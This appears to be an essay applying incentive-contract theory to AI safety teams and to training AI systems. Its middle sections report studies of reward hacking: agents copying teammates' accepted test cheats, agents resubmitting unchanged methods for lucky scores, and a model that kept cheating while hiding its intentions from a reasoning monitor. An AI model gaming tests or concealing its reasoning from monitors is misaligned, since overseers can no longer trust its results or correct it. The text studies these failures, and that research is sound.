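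They measure this aversion by u‴/u′, the third derivative of a person's utility function divided by the first. If the principal's measure is always at least k times the agent's, where k is 1 or more, the best pay curve is approximately concave. A straight line between two points on a concave curve never passes above the curve. If the curve is only approximately concave, the line may pass above it, but at the midpoint the gap is at most δ/4 times the distance between the two results. δ falls to zero as k grows. The theorem also assumes that better results are evidence of more effort, and that this evidence strengthens more slowly at high results.

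Pay is exactly concave wherever the agent's share q of each extra dollar of benefit is small enough:

((1 − q)/q)² ≥ 1/k

With k = 1, this holds whenever the agent gets half or less. A safety team's bonus is presumably far less than half of what its work is worth, so its pay should flatten if the condition on k holds. Concave pay is steepest at poor results, so the agent bears more of the loss when the principal most wants to share it.

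Whether the condition on k holds depends on who the principal is. A regulator, or a founder whose company could disappear after one disaster, may fear a large loss more than the staff do. A shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies probably doesn't, and an employee with a mortgage may worry much more about losing $50,000 than that shareholder does about one company failing. In that case the theorem gives no reason to flatten the employee's pay, though the risk of gambling might still be a reason to do so.

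### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Neglecting safety work often causes harm only after the company has paid the bonus. The company can defer the bonus for a few years and cancel it if harm appears, or it can pay on time and demand the money back if harm appears, which is called a clawback. Deferral is easier to enforce because the company still has the money.

Suppose a team saves $5,000 of effort by skipping a search for failures, and in 20 percent of cases this leads to harm two years later. A $50,000 bonus paid immediately gives the team no financial reason to search. If the company holds the bonus for three years and cancels it if harm appears, skipping the search costs the team $10,000 on average. Even if the team discounts future money at 10 percent a year, that loss is worth about $7,500 today, which is still more than the $5,000 saved. But at that rate the team values the deferred bonus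 at only about $37,600, so the company has to promise about $66,600 to make it as attractive as $50,000 now.

A longer delay doesn't help when harm is rare. If skipping the search leads to harm once in 10,000 cases, the team would need $50 million at stake for its expected loss to reach $5,000, so the company needs inspections instead.

Shared responsibility weakens the incentive further. Suppose ten people each have a $50,000 deferred bonus, and each person who neglects the work adds 2 percentage points to the chance of harm. If everyone loses the bonus when harm occurs, one person's neglect costs that person only $1,000 on average. It also puts nine colleagues' money at risk, and they may want higher salaries to accept that. The company would struggle to limit the penalty to the person responsible, because complicated failures seldom have one obvious cause.

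The harm may also be much larger than anyone's pay. A team that has already lost its $50,000 loses nothing more if a $1 million accident becomes a $1 billion one. This encourages the team to gamble, because its pay rises if it avoids the worst outcomes but falls no further as they get worse. An engineer who finds a serious fault in the second year may keep her bonus by staying quiet until the third year ends, just as a worker can protect an injury-free bonus by not reporting an injury. A company that defers bonuses should therefore cancel them for people who conceal faults and protect them for people who report faults promptly.

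### How Microsoft pays executives for security

Microsoft began linking its executives' pay to security after Chinese and Russian hackers broke into its systems and a US government review board criticised its security culture. Smith (2024) told Congress in written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection*, that culture change requires accountability and that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones. From 1 July 2024, security determined one third of the individual performance evaluation for each senior leader's bonus, according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts*.

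That third is a small part of total pay. Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* shows that the individual evaluation made up 30 percent of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus, so security made up 10 percent. The board scored him 140 percent on security, out of a possible 200. His target bonus was $7.5 million, so he received $1.05 million for security, about 1 percent of his reported pay of $96.4 million. For the other named executives, the individual evaluation was half of the bonus, so a third of it would be about 17 percent.

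Nadella's stock award was much larger, at a target value of $50 million, and none of its metrics concerned security. Four measures of revenue growth determined the basic award, which Microsoft then adjusted for its shareholder returns relative to other large companies. Growth in Xbox revenue counted for 15 percent, or about $7.5 million at target, ten times the $750,000 for security. A serious breach could still cost him money by lowering the share price, but a delayed product could do the same.

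The score for the financial part of the bonus also rises faster with revenue above the target than below it. The published results imply a score of 50 percent at the revenue threshold of $273 billion, 100 percent at the target of $291 billion and 200 percent at the maximum of $307 billion. An extra billion dollars of revenue adds more than twice as much to the score just above the target as just below it. For an executive exactly at the target, a gamble equally likely to add or lose $10 billion of revenue would raise the expected score by about 17 points. Near the maximum, the same gamble would lower the expected score, because the cap limits the gain but not the loss.

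Microsoft's board judged security without a published formula and mostly cited work done, such as dedicating the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to a security programme. Paying for an absence of breaches would be risky. Patrick Niemann of the consultancy EY told HR Brew that a company might reward an executive for a year with no incidents and later discover that attackers had targeted it. HR Brew cites an IBM estimate that companies take more than 200 days on average to detect and contain a breach.

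Deferral would suit a delay of that length, but Microsoft mainly defers pay that isn't tied to the security score. Nadella's stock vests, or becomes his, after three years, while the score affects his annual cash bonus. An executive may keep even deferred stock after a serious failure. If Microsoft dismisses a senior executive without "cause", its severance plan pays a year's salary and target bonus and lets some stock continue to vest. "Cause" covers certain crimes, gross misconduct, repeated failure to do the job, and violations of securities law or of policies meant to prevent lawbreaking, so it might not cover one honest mistake with terrible consequences.

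The next proxy statement, in October 2026, put Nadella's pay at $90.6 million. *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a 5 percent fall in Xbox content revenue reduced his cash bonus. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* gives the bonus as $10.3 million, up from $9.56 million the previous year. Both accounts can be right if the bonus would otherwise have risen further. Neither article gives his new security score.

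### Safety-linked pay at AI companies

Tying pay to security has become more common. According to an EY analysis cited by HR Brew, 12 percent of Fortune 100 companies disclosed that they considered cybersecurity or privacy when setting executive pay in 2023, up from none in 2018.

Pay that depends on AI is much rarer and mostly rewards its use. *AI in Incentive Plans*, written by Haggerty for the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements from 2026 and found 58 companies that included AI in executive incentives. Only about seven of them (12 percent) had an explicit AI metric. One industrial company had replaced an environmental and social component of its bonus with a measure of AI adoption, weighted at about 5 percent. Another organisation gave an executive goals that included setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks. Haggerty warns that paying for deployment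 can reward a company for installing tools that nobody uses meaningfully.

No leading AI developer appears to disclose pay that depends on the safety of its models. Microsoft comes closest, but its security category concerns cyberattacks. The board includes "responsible AI" in its assessment of Nadella's work on culture, alongside recycling, clean water and legal compliance, and gives it no separate weight. Anthropic and OpenAI weren't publicly traded at the time of the proxy statements Haggerty reviewed, so they could have undisclosed safety-linked pay.

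### Paying risk assessors in cash

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in equity (shares or rights to shares), including people who help decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. If such a person finds a serious danger, the company may delay the model and her shares may lose value. The company could remove this conflict of interest by replacing her equity with the same amount in cash.

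Equity gives an assessor some reason to prevent disasters, since they lower the share price, but it leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose a delay would reduce the company's value by 10 percent, and a release carries some chance of a disaster that would destroy the company. An assessor who considers only her shares prefers a delay when that chance is above 10 percent. If the disaster would also cause other people harm equal to nine times the company's value, a delay is worthwhile when the chance is above 1 percent. When the chance is between 1 and 10 percent, her shares give her a reason to approve a release that does more harm than good on average.

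Replacing equity with cash is expensive, especially for a young company that pays in equity because it is short of money, but the company can limit the cost by doing it only for risk assessors. Suppose an employee earns $900,000 a year, two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash would cost $600 million a year for 1,000 employees, but $30 million for 50 assessors. The company would have to define who counts as an assessor, and should include senior managers if they make the final decision. Including them would raise the cost, but if the company pays only its testers in cash, the managers who can overrule them will still have a conflict of interest.

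Recruitment is a more serious difficulty. Good candidates may want a share in the company's growth, and a researcher might refuse to move into risk assessment if it meant giving up future equity. The company could offer more cash, but it would be hard to match what people expect from shares in a fast-growing business. Staff who transfer would also keep their existing shares, so changing their future pay wouldn't immediately remove the conflict.

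Equity makes an assessor's alarms more credible only by making them more expensive for her to raise. Some people defend it as a sign of commitment, since colleagues have good reason to believe an alarm that could cost her a fortune. They may also listen more readily to someone who shares their interests than to someone they see as an outsider. A well-run company would act on the evidence whatever the warning cost her, but not every company is well run. When an assessor with a large shareholding reports no problem, however, her colleagues have less reason to trust her, and a company relies on such reports every time it releases a model.

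A more extreme proposal would pay assessors nothing until events prove them right, and then give them a large prize. That would exclude good people who need an income, and those who accepted might depend on money from someone with other interests. It would also leave assessors unpaid for correctly finding that a model was safe.

On balance, cash seems better than shares for the small group whose main job is to judge risk. Cash doesn't make them independent, because the company still controls their salaries and promotions. If the company defers part of their pay, it should defer cash, since deferred shares would prolong their conflict of interest. No cash bonus should depend on a release going ahead.

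### Terms for outside assessors

A company can also give access to assessors employed by another organisation. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

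In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

The right to publish matters because an employee's warning may reach only the managers who want to release the model. An outside assessor can also inform customers and regulators, which makes the warning harder for the company to ignore. Delaying the report until after the release could remove much of that benefit. Redactions are easier to justify than delays, since a report may contain trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but readers can't check whether a redaction was necessary.

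Outside assessors can have conflicts of interest too. An organisation that studies unreleased models needs companies to give it access, and a harsh report might make them less likely to do so again. A company could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing access for several years and letting someone other than the managers under review decide on renewal.

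## Rewarding AI systems on partial measures

A developer training an AI system has much the same problem as a company paying a safety team. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Like the pay formula, the reward function leaves out some of what matters.

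### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace the gaps in reward functions to much the same causes as the gaps in contracts:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody can think of every circumstance | Designers overlook harmful side effects |
| Planning and drafting cost money | Design and engineering cost money |
| Courts can't verify some things | No known technique can teach the system some goals |
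| The parties plan to renegotiate | Designers plan to revise the reward |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a system that OpenAI rewarded for scoring points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. A better reward would have fixed that case, but they think some error in rewards is largely unavoidable. They advise designers to look for the best incomplete reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

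The multitask model also applies to AI systems. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task, but it also includes not hurting anyone in the break room. The designer of a self-driving car can easily reward a fast trip but not courtesy to other drivers, so it may be best to reward speed less than the technology allows.

The comparison between workers and AI systems fails when something unexpected happens. If a vase appears in the path of someone paid to move boxes, she walks around it, because her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, and she would feel bad about breaking it. Avoiding such damage is an unwritten term of her contract. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people expect of each other, so they can identify far more of these unwritten terms than the robot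 could, but they don't always follow them.

### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026) turned the comparison into a model in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. AI researchers call gaming "reward hacking." In the model, an AI system's output has N dimensions of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers K of them. The system divides a fixed amount of effort, such as computing time, among all N. Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality g(eᵢ), with diminishing returns.

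The company values a unit of quality in dimension i at wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ (which no longer stands for risk aversion). Wang and Huang assume that the system acts as if it put a weight of λ on the evaluation and 1 − λ on what the company really wants. Its effective weight on an evaluated dimension is therefore λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, and its weight on any other dimension is (1 − λ)wᵢ. Dividing by wᵢ gives the distortion index:

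**Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ)** if the evaluation covers dimension i

**Dᵢ = 1 − λ** if it doesn't

The system shifts effort between dimensions until one more unit of effort adds the same reward in each, so Dᵢwᵢg′(eᵢ) is equal across dimensions. The company would prefer wᵢg′(eᵢ) to be equal. A dimension with a low Dᵢ therefore tends to get too little effort.

Suppose a coding agent should write code that passes the visible tests, is easy to read, and handles inputs that the tests leave out. The company values the three equally (w = 1). The evaluation rewards the tests at 4 and readability at 2, and λ is ½. If g(e) = 2√e, effort is proportional to D², so the agent divides a budget of 105 minutes like this:

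| Dimension | D | Ideal minutes | Actual minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | 2.5 | 35 | 75 |
| Readability | 1.5 | 35 | 27 |
| Other inputs | 0.5 | 35 | 3 |

The code is worth 88 percent of what it could be. That fraction is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the effective ones, much as in Baker's model.

Whether a dimension gains or loses effort depends on how its D compares with those of the other dimensions. Wang and Huang state that an evaluated dimension gets too much effort whenever its D is above 1, but readability has a D of 1.5 and gets 8 minutes too few.

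### What follows from the assumptions

If we accept the effective weights, the main result holds for any training method. Suppose an unevaluated dimension got at least its ideal effort. Because its D is the lowest, every evaluated dimension would then get more than its ideal effort, and the total would exceed the budget. Unevaluated dimensions therefore get too little effort, and the output is worth less than it could be.

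Wang and Huang base this on axioms that they think no AI alignment researcher would deny, but the result also needs the assumption that some dimensions of quality don't affect the score at all. One of their axioms is that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does. A single score could still weight all N dimensions correctly, and a system that maximised it would do exactly what the company wants. In reply to a similar objection, they point out that one score can steer a system in only one direction, but a score that weights every dimension correctly would steer it in the right one.

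Evaluation also can't be worthwhile in this model, because with λ = 0 the system already pursues the company's goal perfectly. Putting weight on the score can only make things worse. The system resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's employee who works willingly on a salary, which is a generous assumption about an AI system that nobody has yet trained to do the job.

### Whether anyone can measure λ

Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. But behaviour depends only on the relative sizes of the effective weights. The coding agent would divide its time in the same way if λ were 0.8 and the rewards were 1 and 0.5. Its index for the neglected inputs would then be 0.2 instead of 0.5, but nobody could tell from its work.

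Rewards often have no natural scale, though fixing one would solve the problem. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO, a training method that scores several attempts at a task and divides the differences between the scores by their standard deviation, so multiplying every reward by ten does not change the result.

The proposed comparison can also miss distortion that training has made permanent. A system that learned to flatter users because flattery scored well may keep flattering them when nobody is scoring it. Its behaviour would be the same with and without evaluation, which would suggest a λ near zero.

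A company can rank the dimensions without knowing λ, because D rises with rᵢ/wᵢ among evaluated dimensions and the unevaluated ones come last. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that produce rewards, includes a version of the index that omits λ and compares how well a set of test cases covers each dimension. The user must supply the list of dimensions, so the ranking can't include a danger that nobody has thought of.

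### Whether distortion grows without bound

Many AI systems now work as agents, which use tools such as web browsers and databases. Each tool adds a dimension of quality (whether the agent uses it correctly), and so does each pair of tools that affect each other. If all pairs affect each other, T tools create at least T + T(T − 1)/2 dimensions, or 55 for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. A company that can run only two checks per tool would cover about 36 percent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 4 percent with 100.

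Wang and Huang don't establish that hacking becomes more severe "without bound" as tools are added. An unevaluated dimension has an index of 1 − λ however many such dimensions there are. Their proof relies on distortion rising as coverage falls, but their earlier result shows only that some distortion exists.

The loss can even shrink. The table assumes equally valuable dimensions, λ = ½ and g(e) = 2√e. In the middle column, each evaluated dimension keeps its correct reward (r = w). In the last column, the total reward stays the same, so the reward for each evaluated dimension rises as coverage falls.

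| Share of dimensions evaluated | Value lost, reward per dimension fixed | Value lost, total reward fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

When the reward per dimension is fixed, an evaluation that covers 1 percent of the work barely distracts the agent from the company's goal. The last column is probably closer to real training, since a method like GRPO rescales rewards no matter how little of the work they measure. More tools could therefore make reward hacking much worse through stronger pressure on the few measured dimensions, although the agent can't lose more than all of the value.

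Harm is unlimited in some other models. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study an agent that can take resources away from things its reward doesn't mention. If its optimisation converges, the agent drives each of those things to its minimum, and the loss can be enormous if that minimum is very low. Wang and Huang's agent can at worst ignore a dimension, which leaves that dimension's quality at zero. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's framework and finds that disaster is possible even when the agent cares about every attribute that people do.

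Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that under certain conditions a very capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes produces a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. If the developer limits the agent's capability by the right amount, it produces valuable results. These theorems support limiting what an agent can do as well as what it earns, a precaution that contract theory tends to overlook.

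### When every goal earns a reward

Measuring everything doesn't guarantee the right balance either. Li and colleagues trained language models on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. A bare guess always earns the brevity reward, while a careful attempt earns the correctness reward only if it succeeds. Suppose each reward is 1 point, and careful attempts succeed 60 percent of the time but are too long to earn the brevity reward. A guess then earns 1 point for brevity, while a careful attempt earns 0.6 points on average.

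One model, Qwen3-4B, solved only 22 percent of problems within four attempts after training on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards. It solved 58 percent when brevity earned credit only if the answer was correct, and its answers were still 44 percent shorter than those of a version trained on correctness alone. An employer could copy this rule by paying a speed bonus only for work that passes a quality check.

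### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where they can see which of their colleagues' work gets accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how seeing this affects cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told them not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete, so an agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

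Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| In a team, having seen only honest work | 4% |
| In a team, having seen a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Having seen a cheat after an AI reviewer judged it | 34% |

Agents copied other agents' cheats even though the reviewer rejected 171 of 172. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

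Warnings from honest agents worked best before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent copied one labelled as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared record would stop it from spreading.

Nobody trained or paid these agents during the experiments. A sentence about acceptance made a mostly honest model cheat in nearly half of cases, and seeing a teammate's accepted cheat made it cheat in nearly all of them. If λ describes behaviour, as Wang and Huang intend, it depends on the situation as much as on the model. Agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the AI safety non-profit MIRI, cites Thaman's similar finding that 72 percent of reward-hacking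 episodes included an explicit rationale.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test instead of cheating in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. The rates are weak evidence of how common cheating is in ordinary use, because every problem included a faulty test that the agents could exploit and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

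### AI agents as safety researchers

Developers have begun to use AI agents for safety research, which, like the safety team's job, includes both measured and unmeasured work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents the measured part. For each of ten failures, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small open model, trying to raise its scores on three to five public benchmarks.

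To guard against narrow gains, the researchers scored each method by the geometric mean of its improvements, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. They also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and they hid one benchmark from the agents. The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark. When agents optimised only a single benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

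Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each failure, after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was uneven, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

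A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4 percent). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. A company might similarly collect a safety bonus for a year in which it avoided injuries by luck.

Choosing what to research is harder to measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60 percent of 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. Guessing would give 50 percent. Other researchers agreed with the same choices an estimated 77 percent of the time.

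That gap partly reflects how the benchmark was built. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only 53 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs on which a researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 percent, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the given question, although they were instructed not to focus on it.

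If researchers barely agree on which proposals are good, a developer has little to train a model on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) warns that automated research on such questions could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe.

The two experiments suggest that AI is reducing the human work needed for measured safety research sooner than for the unmeasured kind. Both kinds can benefit if people change how they divide their time. Take the 40-hour safety team whose product was worth √(suite hours × search hours), or 20 when the team was paid a salary. Suppose AI agents add the equivalent of 60 hours of work on the test suite. If the team still splits its time evenly, the value rises to √(80 × 20), or 40. If the team leaves the suite to the agents and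 spends all its time searching, the value rises to √(60 × 40), or about 49. But the suite then gets 60 hours of work instead of 80, so a bonus on the suite score would discourage the better plan.

### Where the comparison with employees fails

Employees find extra work tiring, so an employer has to pay them for it. Extra work by an AI system takes more computing time, which the developer can buy. If an agent neglects the search for new failures, the developer can run another copy only to look for them.

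Models may still respond to a loss of points that exists only in their instructions. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), an agent could keep a local reward of 0.35 points, or give it up and pay a fee k to reveal a hazard to another agent's work. Revealing the hazard was worth 1 point to the team, of which the agent received a share α. A self-interested agent would reveal it only if α was above 0.35 + k. Three models switched to revealing it very close to that threshold, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. Fable 5 revealed the hazard in 97.9 percent of the cases where doing so left it with fewer points, even though it understood the payoffs. But in a fuller version of the game, it revealed hazards 56 percent of the time when there was no fee and never when the fee was 0.40. A developer can't assume that a model will be selfish, or that a model that seems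 generous in one test will be generous in another.

Risk aversion matters even less, because an AI system needs no compensation for risky pay. The risk term therefore drops out of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, leaving only the loss from displaced work. Noise can still distort training or cause lucky resubmissions to be rewarded, but a developer can often reduce it by running the test again.

Weakening a reward may not protect unmeasured work in AI systems the way it does with people. A person offered a small bonus shifts a little effort and stops, while training keeps changing the model in the same direction for as long as it continues. When Li and colleagues lowered the weight on brevity, correctness still collapsed, but later, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed at another.

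The biggest difference is that training changes how the agent tends to behave. An employee whose bonus ends can go back to her old habits, while a trained system keeps the habits that earned its reward. Vaid cites several studies in which models that learned to hack rewards on some tasks went on to misbehave on unrelated ones. Training can also make inspections less reliable. Vaid describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. A developer should therefore keep some of its inspections out of training so it can still find out what the system has learned.

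Developers also have advantages that employers lack. They can try to train a system to care about the unmeasured work, whereas an employer mostly has to hire people who already do. They can run the same system thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions, which gives much better evidence than a company can get from its staff. They can also give copies of one model different jobs. In Vaid's experiments, gpt-5.6-luna readily copied cheats as a worker, but as the reviewer it rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it saw.

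## Drafting and testing a contract for a safety team

The hypothetical AI company now sells six products. Each has a safety team of eight people, who fix failures on a test suite and search for new ones. Team members earn $200,000 a year on average, plus a bonus that depends on the suite score and averages $15,000. Managers want to rewrite the contract because they think the teams search too little.

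### Whether pay is the problem

A new contract won't help people who have no time to search, so it is worth starting with a distinction from *Structural versus Allocative Inefficiency Across Organizational Settings* (van de Poll, 2026). Allocative inefficiency means people put their effort into the wrong things. Structural inefficiency means the organisation's rules, bonuses and reports work against each other, so some effort cancels out however well people divide it.

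To measure this, van de Poll lists the effect of a mechanism, such as a bonus or an approval step, on each of the organisation's goals. M is the total size of these effects, ignoring their signs, and D is their sum with the signs included. The conflict C and the realised performance R are then:

C = 1 − |D|/M

R = E × M × (1 − C)

E is the effort the organisation puts into the mechanism. Suppose the suite bonus adds 3 units of value through extra fixes and loses 2 because the team searches less. Then M is 5 (3 + 2), D is 1 (3 − 2) and C is 0.8, so four-fifths of the bonus's influence cancels out.

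The formula for R is flawed because M × (1 − C) equals |D|, which is never negative. If the bonus reduced searching by 4 units, D would be −1 but R would stay the same, so a harmful bonus would look useful. The company should look at D itself. Van de Poll also attributes 40 to 60 percent of unrealised performance in incentive-heavy organisations to structural causes and 15 to 30 percent to misallocation, but these figures are assumptions. The advice to remove conflicting mechanisms before adjusting rewards is more useful, because organisations tend to add rules and metrics without dropping old ones.

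The company therefore asks the teams to record how they spend two ordinary weeks. Suppose each person spends ten hours a week on status reports for three committees that want much the same information. Replacing these with one report that takes each person two hours a week would free 64 hours a week in each team, about as much as hiring one and a half people. If the records also show that known failures sit for weeks because product teams won't fix them, the safety team needs the authority to send work back, and a bonus would achieve little. If people have time and authority but still don't search for failures, their pay is a more likely cause.

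### What each task is worth

The company next lists the tasks and asks several experts, separately, how an hour of each compares with an hour of suite work.

| Task | Value of an hour | What the company can record | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing failures on the suite | 1 | Failures fixed | Fixes that work only for the tested wording |
| Searching for new failures | 1 to 3 | Search logs and reports | How carefully the team looked |
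| Turning new failures into tests | 1 to 2 | Tests added | Whether a test covers the cause or just one example |
| Advising product teams | Experts disagree widely | Meetings held | Failures that the advice prevented |

If searching is worth 2, the middle of its range, and the tasks moderately compete, the earlier formula gives a suite bonus of zero.

### Salary, bonus and evaluators

The company decides to drop the suite bonus, but that alone would cut average pay by $15,000, and staff would reasonably object. *A/B Contracts* (Georgiadis and Powell, 2022) considers only changes that leave workers at least as well off on average, partly because employees are often sceptical of new contracts. The company therefore raises salaries by $9,000 and sets aside $6,000 a person for a bonus that depends on a panel's judgement. Everyone keeps doing all four tasks, because salaried generalists did better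 than a split team in the earlier comparison.

The panel consists of a safety researcher from another product and two outside experts. They are paid in cash, and nothing they earn depends on a launch. Twice a year they read a random sample of each person's work, including searches that found nothing.

No court would enforce a bonus based on opinion, so the company needs another way to make its promise credible. It fixes the total in writing at $288,000 a year and gives whatever the panel withholds to charity, so harsh ratings don't save it money. Sharing the withheld money among the other staff instead would let people gain from their colleagues' poor ratings and give them less reason to help those colleagues.

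Each person is supposed to carry out one search a month. Inspectors compare one reported search in ten with the logs, and anyone caught reporting a search they didn't do loses the year's $6,000 bonus. Suppose skipping a search saves $300 of effort. Skipping one reduces the expected bonus by $600. Skipping all twelve saves $3,600 but carries a 72 percent chance of losing the bonus, an expected loss of about $4,300.

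The company needs to check whether a person would gain by skipping one search and whether they would gain by skipping all twelve, because they can lose the bonus only once. If each search took $400 of effort, skipping one would still not be worth the risk, but skipping all twelve would be, because it would save $4,800.

### Reporting, disputes and revision

In a memo, OSHA (2018), the US workplace safety regulator, allows employers to withhold a bonus because of a reported injury if they take adequate precautions to ensure that employees feel free to report. It warns that a statement encouraging reports may not be enough when reporting means losing a substantial reward. It suggests rewarding people who identify unsafe conditions, training everyone in their reporting rights, and evaluating how willing employees are to report.

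The memo concerns injuries, but the company can use the same precautions for product failures. Under the company's contract, nobody loses pay because of a failure they report, even one they caused, but anyone who conceals a known failure loses the bonus. Reports go to someone outside the product's management, and nobody can delete a failure or lower its severity unless a second person with no bonus at stake agrees. The panel treats a useful report as good work, but the company doesn't pay a fixed sum per report because that would attract trivial ones.

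Employees have 30 days to challenge a rating or an inspection. Someone who took no part in the original decision reviews the evidence, and the company pays any undisputed amount on time. If many challenges succeed, the company should examine the panel's methods.

The company can change the terms once a year, on a date that everyone knows, and never for work already done. A good year doesn't automatically raise the standard for the next one. Staff who expected a higher standard would have a reason to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect. Each new metric has to replace an old one, to prevent the accumulation that van de Poll describes.

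| Term | Reason | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| One job covering all four tasks | Fixing failures helps people learn where to search | Specialists turn out to be much more productive |
| Average salary of $209,000 | People already search willingly, and nobody takes a pay cut | Staff do little work without a bonus |
| No suite bonus | It would displace searching | Searching proves to be worth clearly less than 2 |
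| Panel bonus averaging $6,000 | No metric records how well people search | Ratings bear no relation to what outside searchers later find |
| Panel mostly from outside the company | Its ratings shouldn't depend on a launch | Outsiders lack the knowledge to judge the work |
| Inspection of one search in ten | It makes skipping searches a bad bet | A search takes more than about $350 of effort |
| No loss of pay for reported failures | The company needs to hear about them | People cause failures in order to report them |
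| Changes once a year | Staff can trust the terms they work under | A term proves dangerous before the year ends |

### Introducing the contract in stages

A sensible-looking contract can backfire. A car manufacturer expected dealers to sell more if it paid their sales bonuses in advance and took the money back from those who missed their targets. The researchers it recruited persuaded it to run a trial first. In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) describe randomly assigning 294 dealerships to receive bonuses before or after the sales. Those paid in advance sold 2.31 fewer cars a month. The researchers estimated that using the scheme across the whole network would have cost the manufacturer more than $1 billion in revenue a year.

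The dealers had separate targets and bonuses for two groups of models. Sales fell in the group with the smaller bonus. Average sales in the other group hardly changed, but fewer dealers finished just short of the target. Some pushed their sales above it, while others sold fewer of those cars, and there is some evidence that these dealers shifted their effort to the group with the smaller bonus. Average sales alone would not have revealed this, so the AI company should examine how results vary between people and tasks as well as the average score.

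With six teams, the company can use a stepped-wedge trial, a design from medical research. As the *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* explains, every group starts under the old arrangement and the groups switch at regular intervals, in random order, until all have switched. Every two months, one more team gives up the suite bonus, and its members get the $6,000 as a flat payment until their panel bonus begins. The teams start the panel bonus in the second year, in a new random order, so that the company can separate the effects of the two changes.

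Staggering the change also provides stronger evidence when there are only six teams. If the company switched three teams at once, there would be only 20 ways to choose them, so luck alone would make those three do better than all the others one time in 20. Six teams can switch one at a time in 720 different orders, so a result that closely follows the actual order is harder to attribute to luck.

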